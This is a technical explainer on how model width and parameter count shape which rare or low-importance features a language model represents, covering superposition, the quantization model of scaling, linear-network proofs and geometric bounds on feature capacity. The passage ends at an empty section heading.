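# How model size affects the representation of rare and low-importance features in language models

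## What it means for a model to represent a feature

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Models range from a few million parameters to many billions, and larger ones tend to do better on material that is rare in training, such as minor places and uncommon words. One explanation is that a larger model has room for more *features*, roughly the properties of a text that the network encodes internally, and that the extra features are less useful than those a smaller model already has. Other explanations fit many of the same observations, and distinguishing between them requires a fairly exact definition of a feature and of what a small model lacks.

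### Tokens, hidden states and size

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. In the models studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), "Harvard" after a space is one token, but without the space it is split into "Har" and "vard". The name of a little-known village will usually be split too, because the strings that have their own token are mostly common ones.

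For each token, the model keeps a hidden state, which is a list of m numbers, where m is the *width*. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states and adds it to them. The number of layers is the *depth*. One part of each layer moves information between token positions, and another part, made of units called neurons, transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

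In the standard design, the parameter count grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so doubling the width gives about four times as many parameters. Models can therefore differ in size because of depth, width or both, though width often accounts for most of the difference. For example, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, and all but the smallest had 16 layers.

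### A feature as a direction

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues use the term for a property of the input that most people would recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* but did not firmly commit to any. An example of a common feature is "the text is in French", and an example of a very rare one is "the text concerns a certain little-known village".

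The usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the m-dimensional space of hidden states. If w₁ is the direction for French and f₁ measures how strongly the feature is present, the hidden state is approximately a sum:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Reading a feature back then means measuring how far h extends along the feature's direction.

There is good evidence that language models represent French as a direction. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that activate almost exclusively for French tokens, and a neuron is a direction that lies along one axis. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) searched for directions of any orientation using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then erased the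 French directions. Erasing a direction d of length one from a hidden state x gives x − (d·x)d, which has no component along d. This worsened predictions of French text more than predictions of Spanish or Japanese text. Predictions of Spanish still got noticeably worse in some layers, where one of the top two French directions was also among the top two for Spanish.

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, typically found fewer than five such directions per language in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Erasing the top two in a layer raised the loss substantially for the target language but hardly at all for others. However, erasing the English directions changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suspect that English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many directions. One direction per feature is therefore an approximation, and it works badly for English,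 the language these models use most.

The village example is hypothetical. A model might represent the village with its own direction, or it might combine directions for the region, small settlements and the spelling of the name. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same possibility for "living female soccer player", which a model could assemble from three more general features. A model could therefore handle a rare subject without a rare feature, which complicates any attempt to count features.

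### Importance

Training lowers the *loss*, the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next. Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. Raising the probability of the right token from 1/16 to 1/4 saves two bits. The importance of a feature is how much representing it lowers the average loss, roughly

importance = frequency × loss saved per occurrence.

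Suppose one token in a hundred is French, and recognising French saves one bit on each of those tokens. The importance of that feature is then 0.01 bits per token. If the village comes up at one token in a hundred million, and recognising it saves three bits there, its importance is 0.00000003 bits per token, more than 300,000 times smaller.

A feature can also be common and unimportant. "The text uses British spelling" might hold for one token in ten, but it changes the prediction only at occasional words like "colour" or "centre". If it saves an average of 0.001 bits per token where it holds, its importance is 0.0001 bits, a hundredth of the French feature's, even though it is ten times as common. A feature can also be unimportant because it is redundant. Once a model represents that a text is in French, "the text contains accented letters" adds little.

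Redundancy also makes a feature's importance hard to measure. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed one French neuron at zero, the loss on French sequences rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and presumably several of them respond to French, so silencing one understates the feature's importance.

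The same product appears under other names. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe *quanta*, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a model either has or lacks. Each quantum lowers the average loss by the probability that a prediction uses it times the drop in loss when it does. Huang and colleagues define the *utility* of a feature as the frequency of a task times the variance in the task's answers that the feature accounts for. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a looser definition, a feature's value for reducing loss, which depends on frequency and other factors. Elhage and colleagues use "importance" more narrowly, for the weight that the loss puts on errors about a feature, and set the frequency separately.

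### Zipf's law

Word counts give some idea of how many rare features there might be. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is about C/r^s, where r is its rank by frequency, C is a constant, and s is close to 1 for most texts. A relation of this form is a *power law*. *Zipf's law revisited* (Linders and Louwerse, 2022) traces the law back to the stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup. The table assumes s = 1 and 70,000 occurrences per million for the top word, about the frequency of "the" in English.

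| Rank of word | Occurrences per million words | Average gap between occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,000 | 14 words |
| 2 | 35,000 | 29 words |
| 10 | 7,000 | 143 words |
| 1,000 | 70 | about 14,000 words |
| 10,000 | 7 | about 143,000 words |
| 100,000 | 0.7 | about 1.4 million words |

Rare words make up a considerable share of all occurrences, even though each one is negligible on its own. With s = 1, the words ranked 1,000 to 10,000 together occur about as often as those ranked 10 to 100. The gaps in the last column also matter, because a model has to retain what it learned from one occurrence until the next.

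Zipf's law is only approximate. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 texts, and one version fitted a little over 40% of them across the whole range of frequencies. Applying the law to features instead of words is an assumption, since nobody has a complete list of the features of English to count. Michaud and colleagues state it as a hypothesis about quanta.

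### Two features in one dimension

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a hidden state of at most a few thousand numbers. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*. The overlap causes *interference*, or crosstalk, in which reading one feature also picks up other active features that overlap with it.

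Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, which has two features and a hidden state of one number. Let French push the number up by one and the village push it down by one:

h = French − village

The readout maps a positive h to French and a negative h to the village. A French text about cooking gives h = +1 and an English text about the village gives h = −1, so the readout is correct for both. A French text about the village gives h = 0, so the readout detects neither feature, although both are present.

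If each feature occurs independently with probability p, both occur together with probability p². The readout of a shared dimension then makes two errors, so the expected error is 2p². Keeping the dimension for French alone and always reporting "no village" gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a fiftyfold difference. Sharing is worse when p is above ½.

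If the two features have different frequencies and errors about either count equally, sharing one number between them gives an expected error of 2 × P(French) × P(village), while dropping the village gives P(village). Because P(village) is a factor in both, sharing produces less error whenever less than half of the text is French, however rare the village is. This assumes that the features are independent. If the village is in France, most texts about it may be in French, and the shared number would fail in those texts.

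How well a feature can be recovered depends as much on the readout as on the geometry. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout of h recovers only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are, while the sign-based readout recovers about 99% at p = 0.01. A poor score from a linear *probe*, a small classifier that reads a named property from a model's activations, is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. Whether training finds the shared arrangement is a separate question. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, some features share dimensions, some get their own and some are absent.

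### Three meanings of capacity

Explanations of why small models do worse often rely on "capacity". Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that go by that name, none of which is the amount of information in the weights. Comparing model sizes requires distinguishing three meanings of the word.

A layer can hold only a limited number of directions before a readout can no longer recover the features. The limit depends mainly on the layer's width and on how much error is tolerable.

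The parameter count also limits how many bits the weights can store. A 16-bit parameter holds at most 16 bits, so a billion of them hold at most two gigabytes, which must cover grammar, facts and skills together. A direction in the hidden state can indicate that a text concerns a particular village, but the name of the river that runs through the village is additional information that must be stored in the weights.

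Capacity can also mean the set of tasks a network learns in training, which may be smaller than the set it could represent. Huang and colleagues trained small networks on a mixture of regression tasks, each of which the networks were able to learn. The narrow networks still failed at the rare tasks in the mixture, because training used their neurons for the frequent and simple ones.

### The scaling law and three accounts of it

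Researchers summarise the effect of size with a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to the measured losses of many models:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to finite data. Fitting the equation gives the constants A, B, α and β. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve A/N^α.

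With unlimited data, the last term vanishes but the size term remains. Huang and colleagues infer that a small model cannot learn some part of the text distribution however long it trains, though they note that the power law may not hold in that limit. Because L is an average over all tokens, the formula doesn't show why the size term shrinks as models grow. A larger model could gain a few thousand rare features, or it could represent every feature slightly better. Three accounts address this question.

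On the *ranked-list account*, which Michaud and colleagues proposed for quanta, a larger model represents every feature a smaller one does, plus others of lower importance. If so, the small model should lack the village feature entirely, and no readout of its hidden state, linear or nonlinear, would recover it.

On the *interference account*, which Liu and colleagues favour for language models, models of different sizes represent largely the same features, but the features overlap less in larger models. If this is right, the village feature should be present in the small model but noisy, with the largest errors on texts where overlapping features are also active.

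According to Huang and colleagues' *retention account*, a small model fails on rare content because updates from frequent content overwrite what it learned between occurrences. This effect, called gradient interference, is distinct from overlap between stored features. If this is right, the village feature should appear in the small model just after a batch that mentions the village and fade before the next such batch. The same number of mentions at shorter intervals should preserve more of the feature.

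## The calculation in which a wider model keeps more of a ranked list

The ranked-list account can be proved for networks in which every operation is linear. Such networks are far simpler than language models, but the proof is short and shows which assumptions produce the list. The quantization model instead assumes a ranked list of skills and derives how the loss should fall with size.

### A linear network with one narrow layer

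Huang and colleagues analyse a network that learns a mixture of regression tasks. Each input x is a long list of independent random numbers with variance 1. Task k makes up a fraction pₖ of the examples. Its answer is also a list of numbers, each of which measures how far x extends along a certain direction:

answer j of task k = √λₖⱼ × (bₖⱼ · x)

Here bₖⱼ is a direction of length one and λₖⱼ is the variance of that answer. All the directions are perpendicular, within a task and across tasks, so learning one task does not help with another. Each direction counts as one feature.

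The network has a single layer of width m, the encoder, which measures how far x extends along m perpendicular directions learned in training. Each task has its own linear readout, but all the readouts use the same m numbers, and there are more than m features.

Let cₖⱼ be the share of a feature's variance that the encoder preserves. It is 1 if bₖⱼ lies entirely within the space of the encoder's directions and 0 if bₖⱼ is perpendicular to that space. The best readout leaves an error of (1 − cₖⱼ)λₖⱼ, so the average loss is

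L = sum over all features of pₖλₖⱼ(1 − cₖⱼ)

No c can exceed 1. Their sum is at most m, because each of the encoder's directions has length one and contributes at most one unit in total. Finding the best encoder therefore means dividing m units among the features, with at most one unit each. Giving a feature one unit lowers the loss by the feature's utility, pₖλₖⱼ. The loss is lowest when the m features with the highest utility get one unit each and the others get none. Principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data, relies on the same argument.

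Widening the layer by one therefore adds the next feature on the list and leaves the others in place. The table shows a case with two tasks, a common one that makes up 85% of the examples and a rare one that makes up 15%. The variances within each task are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

| Width | Feature added | Utility | Variance missed, common task | Variance missed, rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common, first | 0.850 | 39% | 100% |
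| 2 | common, second | 0.213 | 24% | 100% |
| 3 | rare, first | 0.150 | 24% | 39% |
| 4 | common, third | 0.094 | 17% | 39% |
| 5 | common, fourth | 0.053 | 13% | 39% |
| 6 | rare, second | 0.038 | 13% | 24% |
| 7 | common, fifth | 0.034 | 11% | 24% |

At width 2 the network has learned no features of the rare task. It learns the first at width 3 and the second at width 6, before it has learned all the features of the common task. The ranking therefore applies to individual features, not whole tasks, and a network of intermediate width can represent part of the rare task. The network keeps the features whose utility pₖ/j² is above a cut-off shared by all tasks, so the number it keeps for each task grows with the square root of that task's frequency. The common task is 5.7 times as frequent as the rare one but has only about 2.4 times as many features.

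The width at which the network learns the rare task depends on the task's complexity as well as its frequency. If the task's total variance were all in a single feature, that feature's utility would be 0.25, and the network would learn the whole task at width 2. If the variances were unchanged but the task's frequency were 0.25% instead of 15%, the network would learn none of it until width 20.

Huang and colleagues checked the formula by training networks of this kind on 32 tasks, the rarest of which made up as little as 0.25% of the examples. The loss on each task matched the prediction as the width varied, and training ten times longer brought no improvement. The proof covers only the best encoder at each width, but Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that they also expect features to appear in this order during training.

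### Power laws from a truncated list

The loss remaining at width m is the sum of the utilities of the features left out. If the utility at rank i is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), this sum is roughly proportional to 1/m^a, which is a power law. In the two-task example, a is 1, so doubling the width about halves the remaining loss.

Older theories of scaling have the same kind of cut-off. Many concern kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples under a fixed measure of similarity. Each prediction is a sum of patterns of different strengths, and limited data is enough to fit only the stronger ones. Michaud and colleagues describe two such theories, one in which Bordelon and colleagues wrote the error as a sum over the patterns, and one in which Bahri and colleagues related scaling exponents to how quickly the patterns' strength falls off. Maloney,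 Roberts and Sully derived a joint law for parameters and data from a random-feature model, in which the inner weights keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the readout. A model with m random features can fit at most m independent patterns, and in practice it captures mostly the strong ones.

The patterns in these theories are mathematical functions over all possible inputs, so there is no reason to expect one of them to be "the text is in French". The theories support the idea that a small model keeps only the top of a ranked list of patterns more strongly than the idea that it lacks some nameable feature.

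A power law can also arise without a ranked list. In a theory by Sharma and Kaplan, the network approximates a function on a surface of fairly low dimension, and the scaling exponent depends on that dimension. A larger network approximates the function more finely, but the smaller one isn't missing any particular item. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* combines this theory with the quanta picture, using percolation theory, the study of how clusters form. In its model, a dataset consists either of one dominant surface or of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and the ranked list applies to the clusters. A power-law loss curve is therefore only weak evidence for the ranked-list account.

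### Deriving the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues assume that well-trained networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the probability of needing the kth quantum on a given token follows a power law,

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ

where α is positive and ζ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the simplest version each token depends on exactly one quantum. The loss on that token is b if the model lacks the quantum and a if it has it, with the same a and b for every quantum. The ranking by importance is then simply a ranking by frequency. A model with the first n quanta has an average loss of

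L = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + pₙ₊₃ + …)

Replacing the sum with an integral gives approximately n^−α/(αζ), so the loss above the floor a is proportional to n^−α. As in the linear network, this remaining loss comes from the tail of a ranked list.

To get from quanta to parameters, Michaud and colleagues suppose that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and

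L − a ∝ N^−α

The data exponent is different. Suppose that a network needs τ examples of a quantum in order to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about Dpₖ examples of the kth quantum, so the last one learned is the one for which Dpₙ = τ. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and therefore

L − a ∝ D^−α/(α+1)

The exponent is smaller for data than for parameters because each further quantum is rarer than the one before. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta reduces the remaining loss by 60% and takes ten times as many parameters but 25 times as much data. Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent as for data when training in a single pass, assuming that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

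Other assumptions about a and b also give power laws, in some cases with a small logarithmic correction. The ranked-list account depends most on the assumptions that features have a fixed order and that each takes up a fixed amount of capacity. Together, these imply that a larger model has every feature a smaller one has.

### Evidence for the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data that meets its assumptions. They made 500 subtasks, each defined by three positions in a string of 100 random bits. The correct answer is whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even, and a separate set of control bits indicates which subtask applies. Knowing only two of the three bits is no better than guessing, so a model more or less has to learn each subtask completely or not at all.

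The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of all examples and the rarest about one in 17,000, or roughly one example in each training batch of 20,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps. In separate runs, they varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

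The average loss fell smoothly as a power law, while the loss on any one subtask stayed high until the network or dataset reached a certain size and then dropped. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The results for width were noisier than those for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest this may be because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns. If so, even networks that differ only in their starting weights share only approximately the same list. The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that language has the required structure.

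To look for quanta in a language model, they used the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters apart from its token embeddings. They selected 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently. For each token they computed the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter affects the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that tokens which rely on the same part of the network should have similar ones. Many of the groups were coherent. In one, the tokens all continued a numerical sequence, though the numbers themselves varied. Most groups involved predicting the same token each time, though usually for a recognisable reason.

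If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should follow the power law. The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent of about 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.08 when group size is plotted against rank on logarithmic scales. The measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and call the agreement very rough, which is fair because a small difference in slope greatly changes the prediction. Halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters at an exponent of 0.083, but 18 times as many at 0.24, the exponent implied by the measured slope. Some of the curves were also not clean power laws, and a noisy simulation of the clustering process produced similar-looking curves.

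The method is also limited for comparing model sizes because it used only one small model and only tokens that this model already predicted well. The groups therefore could not include any quantum that the model lacked. Even if the group sizes had matched perfectly, the result would provide little evidence about whether larger models have the same quanta plus rarer ones.

More recent evidence comes from how parameters and data combine. The scaling law introduced earlier adds a term for each, which means that extra data should help models of every size equally. On a ranked list it should help small models less, since they soon run out of room. Michaud returned to this question in a 2026 essay, *On Neural Scaling and the Quanta Hypothesis*. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, write the resulting law as

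L = L₀ + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

where D counts unique tokens.

Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, adjusting the number of passes over the data for each combination. Larger models benefited more from extra data, as the ranked list would predict. The quanta formula, which has four adjustable constants, fitted the 20 results with a typical error of 0.0125 in the loss, compared with 0.0265 for the additive formula, which has five. When fitted to the other runs, the quanta formula also predicted the runs with the most data about twice as accurately. Xu and colleagues got a lower error, 0.0080, by adding a constant for how sharply the bottleneck shifts from parameters to data.

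These results support a common limit on how much a model can learn, rather than two separate penalties. However, the formula does not require discrete quanta, since a continuous spectrum with the same tail could give the same curve. The runs were also small and repeated their data, unlike most large-scale pretraining.

### Does training follow the list?

The step count in the quantization model depends on the assumption that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), including Michaud, found a case where this fails. They trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. Performance on it hardly improved until the network had learned the common task, then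 improved quickly. They named this the Domino effect.

To explain this, they reduced a network to a point in parameter space. Each task has a direction in that space, and the skill level on a task is how far the network has moved in its direction. The time needed to learn a rare task depends on the training algorithm. Plain gradient descent adds the tasks' gradients, so tasks with perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other, and the rare task's learning time grows roughly as 1/p. Sign gradient descent changes every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to determine whether to increase or decrease it. The common task's larger gradient determines nearly all of these changes until that task is almost learned, and then the rare task's gradient determines them. As the rare task becomes rarer, its total learning time levels off at about twice that of the common task.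 Adam, which most language-model developers use in some form, fell between the two.

A simplified version treats parameters as a resource that tasks share in proportion to their gradients. If uᵢ is the part of task i still to learn, the shortfalls of all the tasks are linked by

uᵢ = C^pᵢ

where C starts at 1 and falls towards 0 during training. Take two tasks with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1. When the network has learned 99% of the common one, it has learned about 40% of the rare one. The order is still the order of frequency, but the stages overlap considerably.

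The most extreme simplification is the Domino model, in which skills are learned strictly one after another. If each skill takes the same time, the number of quanta learned grows in proportion to the number of steps S, and the remaining loss falls as S^(−α). The quantization model predicts S^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 0.4, the exponents are 0.4 and 0.29, so a toy experiment could distinguish the two models. For α = 0.083, they are 0.083 and 0.077, which would be very hard to distinguish in a language model.

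In the resource version, larger models also get further down the list because they learn faster. At a fixed learning rate, learning speed is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large learns every skill twice as fast. At any given step it has learned more rare skills, even if the smaller model has room for them and would eventually catch up. In the linear network of Huang and colleagues, the smaller model never catches up. Developers usually lower the learning rate for larger models, which would offset some of this advantage, so its importance in real pretraining is unclear. But comparing two models after the same number of steps can't show whether the smaller one lacks rare skills because it has too little room or because it hasn't trained for long enough.

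### What changes when the assumptions do

The assumption that every task takes the same number of parameters is probably the easiest to relax. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) restates the quantization model with a separate parameter requirement Cₖ for each task, but still assumes that the model learns tasks in order of frequency until it runs out of parameters. When the requirements differ, that order is no longer always best. Suppose one task occurs in 1% of predictions and takes 1,000 parameters, while ten others occur in 0.5% each and take 100 parameters apiece. If learning any task saves the same loss each time it occurs, a model with 1,000 spare parameters reduces its loss five times as much by learning the ten rarer tasks as by learning the common one.

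It then makes sense to rank items by importance per unit of capacity. A small model might have some rare facts that need little capacity but lack a more important skill that needs a lot. A larger model might also lack something that a smaller one has. With room for five units, the best choice could be a skill that takes up all five and has an importance of seven. With room for six, it could be better to replace that skill with one that takes up six and has an importance of ten. Such replacements should matter less when each item is tiny compared with the model, which seems likely for individual facts.

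The exponent also changes if some quanta need more capacity than others. If the capacity a quantum needs grows in proportion to its rank, the total for n quanta grows as n², and the loss falls as N^(−α/2) instead of N^(−α). The curve is still a power law, so the measured exponent alone does not give the distribution of frequencies.

Features are also unlikely to be independent. In the linear network, a direction's utility is the sum of its utilities for the tasks it serves. If a rare task uses only directions that a common task also needs, even a narrow network can do the rare task. Features for French and for small settlements could help a model represent the little-known village from the previous section in this way. Dependence can also make a skill less useful, if the skill is useless without another that is rarer or harder to learn. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy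 of dependent quanta might be more realistic than a single list ordered by frequency.

In the linear network, the list must be the same at every size because the utilities depend only on the data. This may not hold for language models. A small model might store the answers to common sums while a larger one learns to add, so the larger model would replace an item on the list rather than add one. Michaud and colleagues leave open the possibility that scaling changes what networks learn altogether.

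They think discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, since language models typically seem to improve gradually with scale. They can explain this by supposing that most tokens depend on many quanta, but they admit that treating learning as smooth could be simpler. The ranked-list account does not require each task to be learned all at once. In the two-task example, the rare task improved in steps as the model represented more of its features, and with enough small features the improvement would look smooth.

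Leaving out superposition is a bigger simplification. The linear network gains nothing by giving two features overlapping directions, because the shares of variance it preserves cannot add up to more than m. If two features split one dimension equally, the network preserves half a unit of variance for each. That is as good as keeping only one of them if they are equally useful, and otherwise worse than keeping the more useful one. This limit depends on the readout being linear. With the sign-based readout from the previous section's two-feature example, one dimension preserves nearly two units of variance when both features are rare. A network with such a readout can add a rare feature without giving up a common one, as long as the two seldom occur together.

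## How many features a layer of given width can hold

A readout with a threshold lets features share dimensions, so a layer of width m can hold more than m features. How many more depends largely on k, the number of features active at once. Nobody knows k or the total number of features, n, for a real language model. The examples below assume n = 1,000,000 and k = 20, and most use m = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B.

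### Nearly orthogonal directions

Only m directions can be exactly perpendicular in m dimensions, but allowing a small overlap raises the count enormously. The overlap of two directions of length one is their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Suppose each coordinate of each direction is +1/√m or −1/√m, chosen at random. The overlap of two such directions is an average of m random signs, most of which cancel. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard bound on such averages: the overlap exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). Since n directions form about n²/2 pairs, a set with no overlap above μ must exist whenever

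n < e^(mμ²/4)

At μ = 0.1, this formula guarantees about 28,000 directions for a width of 4,096 and about 780 million for a width of 8,192, since doubling the width squares the count. For a width of 1,024 it guarantees only 13, fewer than the 1,024 perpendicular directions that exist anyway, so the exponential growth matters only once mμ² is fairly large.

There is also a minimum overlap, called the Welch bound. Put the overlaps of all n directions in an n × n matrix, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this matrix add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squared entries add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal n/m each. That total is n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives the smallest possible mean squared overlap:

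(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

If a layer of width m represents n features, and n is much larger than m, the largest overlap between any two feature directions must be at least about 1/√m. At a width of 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Once a layer has many more features than dimensions, adding features barely changes the minimum mean squared overlap between them. In a layer with m dimensions, this minimum is about 0.9/m with ten times as many features as dimensions and 0.999/m with a thousand times as many. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, as Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) note in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, so a careful arrangement is only slightly better than a random one by this measure.

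Directions can meet the Welch bound exactly only if they are equiangular, which means all pairs overlap by the same amount, ignoring sign. Three directions at 120° in a plane are an example. At width m, an equiangular set can have at most m(m + 1)/2 members. This is because each direction w gives an m × m matrix wwᵀ. These matrices are symmetric, so each has m(m + 1)/2 free entries, and for an equiangular set they are linearly independent. There can't be more independent matrices than free entries. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites this as Gerzon's bound and uses it to rule out an equiangular set of four in a plane. At a width of 4,096, the limit is about 8.4 million. It applies only to equiangular sets, and the feature directions in a language model don't have to be equiangular.

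Shi and colleagues describe another measure, the *feature capacity* of Scherlis and colleagues. For directions of length one, a feature's capacity is 1 divided by the sum of its direction's squared overlaps with every feature's direction, including its own. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, each feature in an opposite pair has ½, and each of three at 120° has ⅔. The capacities cannot add up to more than the layer's width m, so a million features in 4,096 dimensions average at most about 0.004 each. A feature with such a low capacity can still be readable, because the measure doesn't account for how often the overlapping features are active or what kind of readout the model uses.

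### Reading the features back

Even well-separated directions can become ambiguous when several features are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with red, green and blue as three directions 120° apart in a plane. A dark red, made of one-third red with no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red and two-thirds each of green and blue, so no readout can tell them apart. If at most two of the three primaries are active at once, though, each point has only one interpretation.

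If k features are active, each with a value of at most 1, the interference in a linear readout of any feature is at most kμ, where μ is the largest overlap between two feature directions. To keep the error below ε, overlaps must therefore be about ε/k or smaller. By the formula for random directions, this requires a width of order k² log n for a fixed ε. At a fixed k, the number of readable features still grows exponentially with width.

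Garg and colleagues prove that no linear readout can do much better if it has to work for every combination of k features. The width m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), even if the model reads each feature along a different direction from the one it writes to. Their proof starts from an n × n matrix of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most m. An earlier theorem by Alon implies that a matrix of such low rank has a large off-diagonal entry. Applying this to every sufficiently large subset of the features gives so many interfering pairs that some readout must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of these push the readout in the same direction, and activating those k together makes the error too large.

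They show that the same limit holds for features that are either on or off, even with a threshold on the readout. The threshold worked well in the earlier French and village example only because the two features were rarely active together. A guarantee for every combination of features must also cover the rare cases where the threshold fails.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse both kinds of guarantee for a readout that adds a constant to each linear reading and then replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). With suitable directions, the readout correctly identifies every combination of up to about √m active features. If features occur independently at random, it almost always succeeds with up to about m/log n active features. In one example, 50 equiangular directions in 25 dimensions overlap by 1/7. The readout recovers every combination of three active features and at least one combination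 of six, but not every combination of four. Assuming independence is optimistic for text, where features for French, France and French villages tend to occur together.

Sparse recovery, a method from compressed sensing, is more powerful. It picks the set of feature values with the smallest total size among those that could have produced the hidden state. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, it recovers every combination of k features out of n exactly at a width of order k log(n/k). However, it must solve an optimisation problem for each input, which a single network layer generally can't do. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the compressed-sensing limits as an upper bound on the superposition possible in their toy model.

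The table compares the widths, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Width needed | Width for k = 20, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension per feature | Any | n | 1,000,000 |
| Linear, with or without a threshold | Every combination of k features | Between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n | 1,400 to 5,500 |
| Linear with a threshold | Most random combinations of about k features | k log n | 280 |
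| Sparse recovery | Every combination of k features | k log(n/k) | 220 |

The last column is useful for comparing the rows but not for judging a real model, because it omits large constants. With these, the random construction needs about 88,000 dimensions rather than 5,500 to guarantee a linear error below ½. The condition that Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove for random combinations requires more than 3,000 dimensions, rather than 280, to keep the chance of failure below 1%. The proofs apply only at these widths, but smaller widths may work in practice.

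The exponential count is also compatible with the linear network of the previous section, which could preserve only m units of variance, because the two results use different measures of error. At a width of 4,096, twenty active features with random directions cause interference with a variance of 20/4,096, or about 0.005. Its typical size, 0.07, is small compared with the gap between 0 for an absent feature and 1 for a present one, so a threshold at ½ removes nearly all of it. But a feature that is active in 20 of every million inputs has a variance of only 0.00002, about 240 times less than the interference, so always answering "absent" would give a lower squared error than the raw linear reading.

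### Numerical precision

All these limits assume exact numbers. With unlimited precision, even a layer of width one could record which features are active. For example, if twenty features are active and each has a six-digit label, writing the labels in a row gives a single 120-digit number. That number identifies all twenty features, but a linear readout could not decode it.

Real hidden states have rounding and noise. Shi and colleagues give the resulting limit for coordinates that lie between −R and R and whose values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable. A layer of width m then has at most

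(1 + 2R/δ)^m

distinguishable states. There are about 2³³⁸ ways to choose 20 features from a million, so identifying the active ones takes 338 bits. If each coordinate has 256 distinguishable values, 43 coordinates are enough. If only the sign of each coordinate is reliable, it takes 338. Precision is therefore unlikely to be the tightest limit on a layer with thousands of dimensions, though a model that also records how strongly each feature is active needs more bits.

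### Computing with stored features

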